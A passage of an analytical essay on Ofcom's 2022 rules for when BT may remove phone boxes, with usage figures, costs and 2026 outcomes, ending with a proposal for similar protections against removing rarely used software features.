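The emergency calls made up about 3% of the total. BT told Ofcom that operators identify about a third of emergency calls from boxes as hoaxes, and that it believes the true number is much higher. That leaves at most 96,000 genuine emergency calls, or about 2% of all calls.

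Only 0.5% of calls from phone boxes were to Childline, but these made up 3.7% of all calls to Childline, according to the NSPCC, the charity that runs it. Ofcom notes that some people don't feel comfortable calling a helpline from their own phone, for example because of abuse at home. These people can still need a phone box even if they own a mobile.

### From a local veto to four criteria

The law requires BT, and KCOM in Hull, to provide enough phone boxes to meet people's reasonable needs. Until 2022, a council could veto the removal of a box if the next one was at least 400 metres' walk away.

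Councils used the veto very unevenly. In 2019/20, 60 of 309 councils blocked every removal that BT proposed in their area, while one council accepted all 35 proposed in its area. At least 95 objections were based only on the appearance of a traditional red kiosk, and about 82 gave no reason. Shropshire Council rightly replied that places with different needs will naturally make different decisions, but this doesn't explain the objections about appearance.

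In June 2022, Ofcom replaced the veto with a rule. BT must now keep the last box at a site if any one of these conditions holds:

- at least one of the four national mobile networks doesn't cover the site
- the site has a high frequency of accidents or suicides
- people made 52 or more calls from the box in the past 12 months
- there is other evidence of a reasonable need, such as calls to helplines or use during a flood

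Only one of the four conditions is a usage count, and a low count alone isn't enough to justify removing a box. The conditions on coverage and accidents also protect people who have never used the box, which gives some weight to option value. When Ofcom proposed the rule, it argued that a box with few calls can still be a lifeline if one of those calls comes from a distressed child or an accident victim.

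If none of the conditions holds, BT must put a notice on the box, send its evidence to the council and allow 90 days for a reply. The council can then ask for a review by a senior BT employee who had no part in the decision. Ofcom refused to make itself a further stage of appeal, but it can investigate complaints and order BT to put a box back.

### A box with ten calls a year

If people make ten calls a year from a phone box, then at the national average rate about one genuine emergency call would come from it every five years, so one year's records would probably show none. Ten calls is about 2% of the 494 a year that BT estimates a box needs to cover its costs.

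Whether BT can remove it depends on the circumstances:

| Circumstances | Can BT remove the box? |
|---|---|
| Another box is 300 metres' walk away | Yes, without consultation |
| It is the last at its site, and one network has no signal there | No, even if nobody ever calls from it |
| It is the last at its site, and it worked for only two months of the year | Probably not, because ten calls in two months suggests about 60 a year |
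| It became the last at its site when BT removed a box with 45 calls in the past year | No, because the two boxes' calls add up to 55 |
| It is the last at its site, and several of the calls were to Childline | Probably not, because they are evidence of need |
| It is the last at its site, with full coverage, few accidents and only ordinary calls | Yes, after consulting the council |

Under Ofcom's *Guidance on public call boxes*, BT must visit the site to test the signal if Ofcom's online coverage checker doesn't show good indoor coverage from all four networks. It has to make at least five one-minute calls on each network from points within 50 metres, and at least 90% must succeed. If BT makes only five calls on a network, a single failure is enough to protect the box.

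The protection for helpline calls is less certain. BT has agreed to contact Helplines Partnership, which represents helplines, before it proposes removing a box from which people make 12 or more calls a year to the group's members. A box with only ten calls a year falls below that threshold, even if all ten came from children in danger. Its protection would depend on BT accepting those calls as sufficient evidence of need, or on the council or Helplines Partnership arguing to keep it.

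### Protection for some boxes, removal for others

Ofcom announced the rule in *Stronger protections for thousands of essential phone boxes* (2022). Its full statement adds that BT would probably be able to remove more boxes than before. Both descriptions are accurate, because Ofcom expected the criteria to protect about 5,000 of roughly 20,000 boxes. About 9,200 of BT's boxes were the last at their site, so about 4,000 of these were no longer protected by a possible veto. The veto had not applied to the other boxes.

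Keeping 5,000 boxes isn't very expensive. Phone companies are replacing the old telephone network, and BT estimated that adapting each box would cost £300 to £400. Including development costs but not repairs or maintenance, the total for 5,000 boxes is £1.8 million to £2.3 million, about half of what BT expected to pay under the old process.

BT also estimated that checking the mobile signal would cost about £300 a site, nearly as much as adapting the box. Ofcom expected at least 2,700 sites to need a check, which would cost about £800,000, plus £170,000 to set up the testing. Testing need more carefully can therefore use up much of the money it is meant to save, although removing a box also saves BT the cost of future repairs.

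Whether a particular box is worth keeping depends on what callers would do without it. Suppose the ten-call box costs £500 a year and someone makes a genuine emergency call from it every five years. Each emergency call then costs £2,500, ignoring the value of the other calls. That is good value if the caller had no other way to get help, but not if they had a working mobile.

Critics disagreed about whether the rule protected too few phone boxes or too many. Shropshire Council warned that it could lose almost all its remaining boxes, because many had no more than two calls a year. Scottish Borders Council and two MPs wanted a threshold of eight calls. BT preferred 120, and thought a signal from one network should count as coverage, because a mobile can make emergency calls on any network. Ofcom answered that people also need to call helplines and relatives.

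Unlike Shropshire, KCOM feared having to keep too many boxes, including those that attracted drug dealing, because about 98% of its boxes were used for at least 52 calls a year. Ofcom therefore allows companies to leave hoax calls and calls linked to crime out of the count. Ofcom rejected the threshold of eight as too low, and declined to protect large numbers of boxes just in case an accident happened nearby. It gives weight to option value only where there is a specific reason to expect a need.

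### What happened to the boxes

BT's *Public payphones service levels and closures* gives figures for the year to March 2026, which can be compared with those that BT gave for two years earlier:

| | Year to March 2024 | Year to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes left at the end of the year | 15,680 | 10,338 |
| Boxes not in full working order at the end of the year | 3,280 | 1,921 |
| Removals proposed | 903 | 1,099 |
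| Last boxes at a site removed | 312 | 0 |
| Last boxes at a site kept after outside representations | 13 | 156 |
| Last boxes at a site kept after a review | 0 | 22 |

In the later year, BT kept 178 boxes after representations or a review, about 16% of that year's proposals. The percentage is approximate because some of these cases may have begun the year before. BT had initially judged that none of these boxes met the criteria, so outside scrutiny evidently changed many decisions. This is better evidence than a petition because it comes from a record of all the proposals.

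BT was still removing boxes despite the zero in the table. Some proposals were still open in March 2026. In one, a letter to the Forest of Dean council, BT (2026) proposed removing three boxes "due to declining usage" and gave until 5 May for objections. The total number of boxes also fell by a third in two years, presumably largely because BT can remove a box without asking anyone if it isn't the last at its site.

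Nearly a fifth of the boxes that remained in March 2026 weren't in full working order. A rule against removal is of little use to a caller who finds the phone broken. Faults also lower the usage count, which is why Ofcom requires BT to estimate the calls that would have been made if the phone had worked.

Councils can help find faults that BT may not know about. Shropshire Council's *BT payphones* describes a 2026 proposal to remove 17 boxes, all with fewer than 52 calls. The council asked residents whether any of the boxes had been out of order and began its own check of the mobile signal.

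The rule was still in force in April 2026, according to Ofcom's *Public phone boxes* (2023). Some of the pressure since then has been for faster removal. In *Public Telephones*, Narayan (2026), a government minister, answered a parliamentary question about disused and dilapidated boxes on high streets. The minister said that officials were discussing the problem with BT, and that the number of boxes had fallen from about 92,000 in the early 1990s to about 11,000 in 2025.

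### What a rule for software would need

Phone boxes are unusually easy to write a rule for. They all do much the same job, so walking distance is a fair test of whether one can replace another. The number dialled can also show, without anyone listening in, that a call is urgent.

Software would need a different test for substitutes. Before removing a voice command for sending payments, for example, a company could ask 20 people who can't use their hands to send a payment some other way. If fewer than 18 succeeded, the command would count as having no adequate substitute. That threshold copies Ofcom's 90% standard for mobile calls, and the right figure for software might be higher or lower.

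The rule would then need grounds for protection that don't depend on use. It could cover features that people need in an emergency, to recover an account or money, or to use a product despite a disability. Naming these purposes in advance is safer than looking for urgent uses in the data. A chatbot company would have to analyse private conversations to find such uses, and OpenAI's estimates show how uncertain the results can be.

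A usage threshold could still protect other features if the company counted properly. Amazon would have had to report the share of eligible customers who used its Echo privacy setting. YouTube would have had to consider the captions that viewers wrote but channel owners never approved. Many of Chrome's business customers switch off usage reporting, so its usage counts would need a correction like the one for broken phone boxes.

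Giving notice of a removal is harder for software than for a phone box. A 90-day notice inside an app, like a short A/B test, would miss most people who need a feature only about once a year. The company would also have to consult groups that know the affected users, as BT does with Helplines Partnership.

Costs vary much more for software than for phone boxes, so the rule would need an exception for features that cost more than they are worth. But the company should have to publish its cost estimate, which YouTube and OpenAI didn't do. British law has a similar safeguard, a procedure for deciding whether the duty to provide phone services has become an unfair burden on BT.

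Security needs separate treatment, as the XSLT case showed. A rule should protect what people can do and leave the company free to replace the code. If no safe replacement is affordable, the company may still have to remove the feature.

Finally, someone outside the company has to enforce the rule, because voluntary promises, like Altman's about notice for GPT-4o, aren't enough. The European Accessibility Act already sets some requirements for disabled people's access, but protecting other rare needs would require a new law or a binding contract. A regulator could order a company to restore a feature only if the company still had a working version. If a need arises at random about once a year, keeping that version for a year after the switch-off would give about 63% of the people with that need time to discover the loss and complain.
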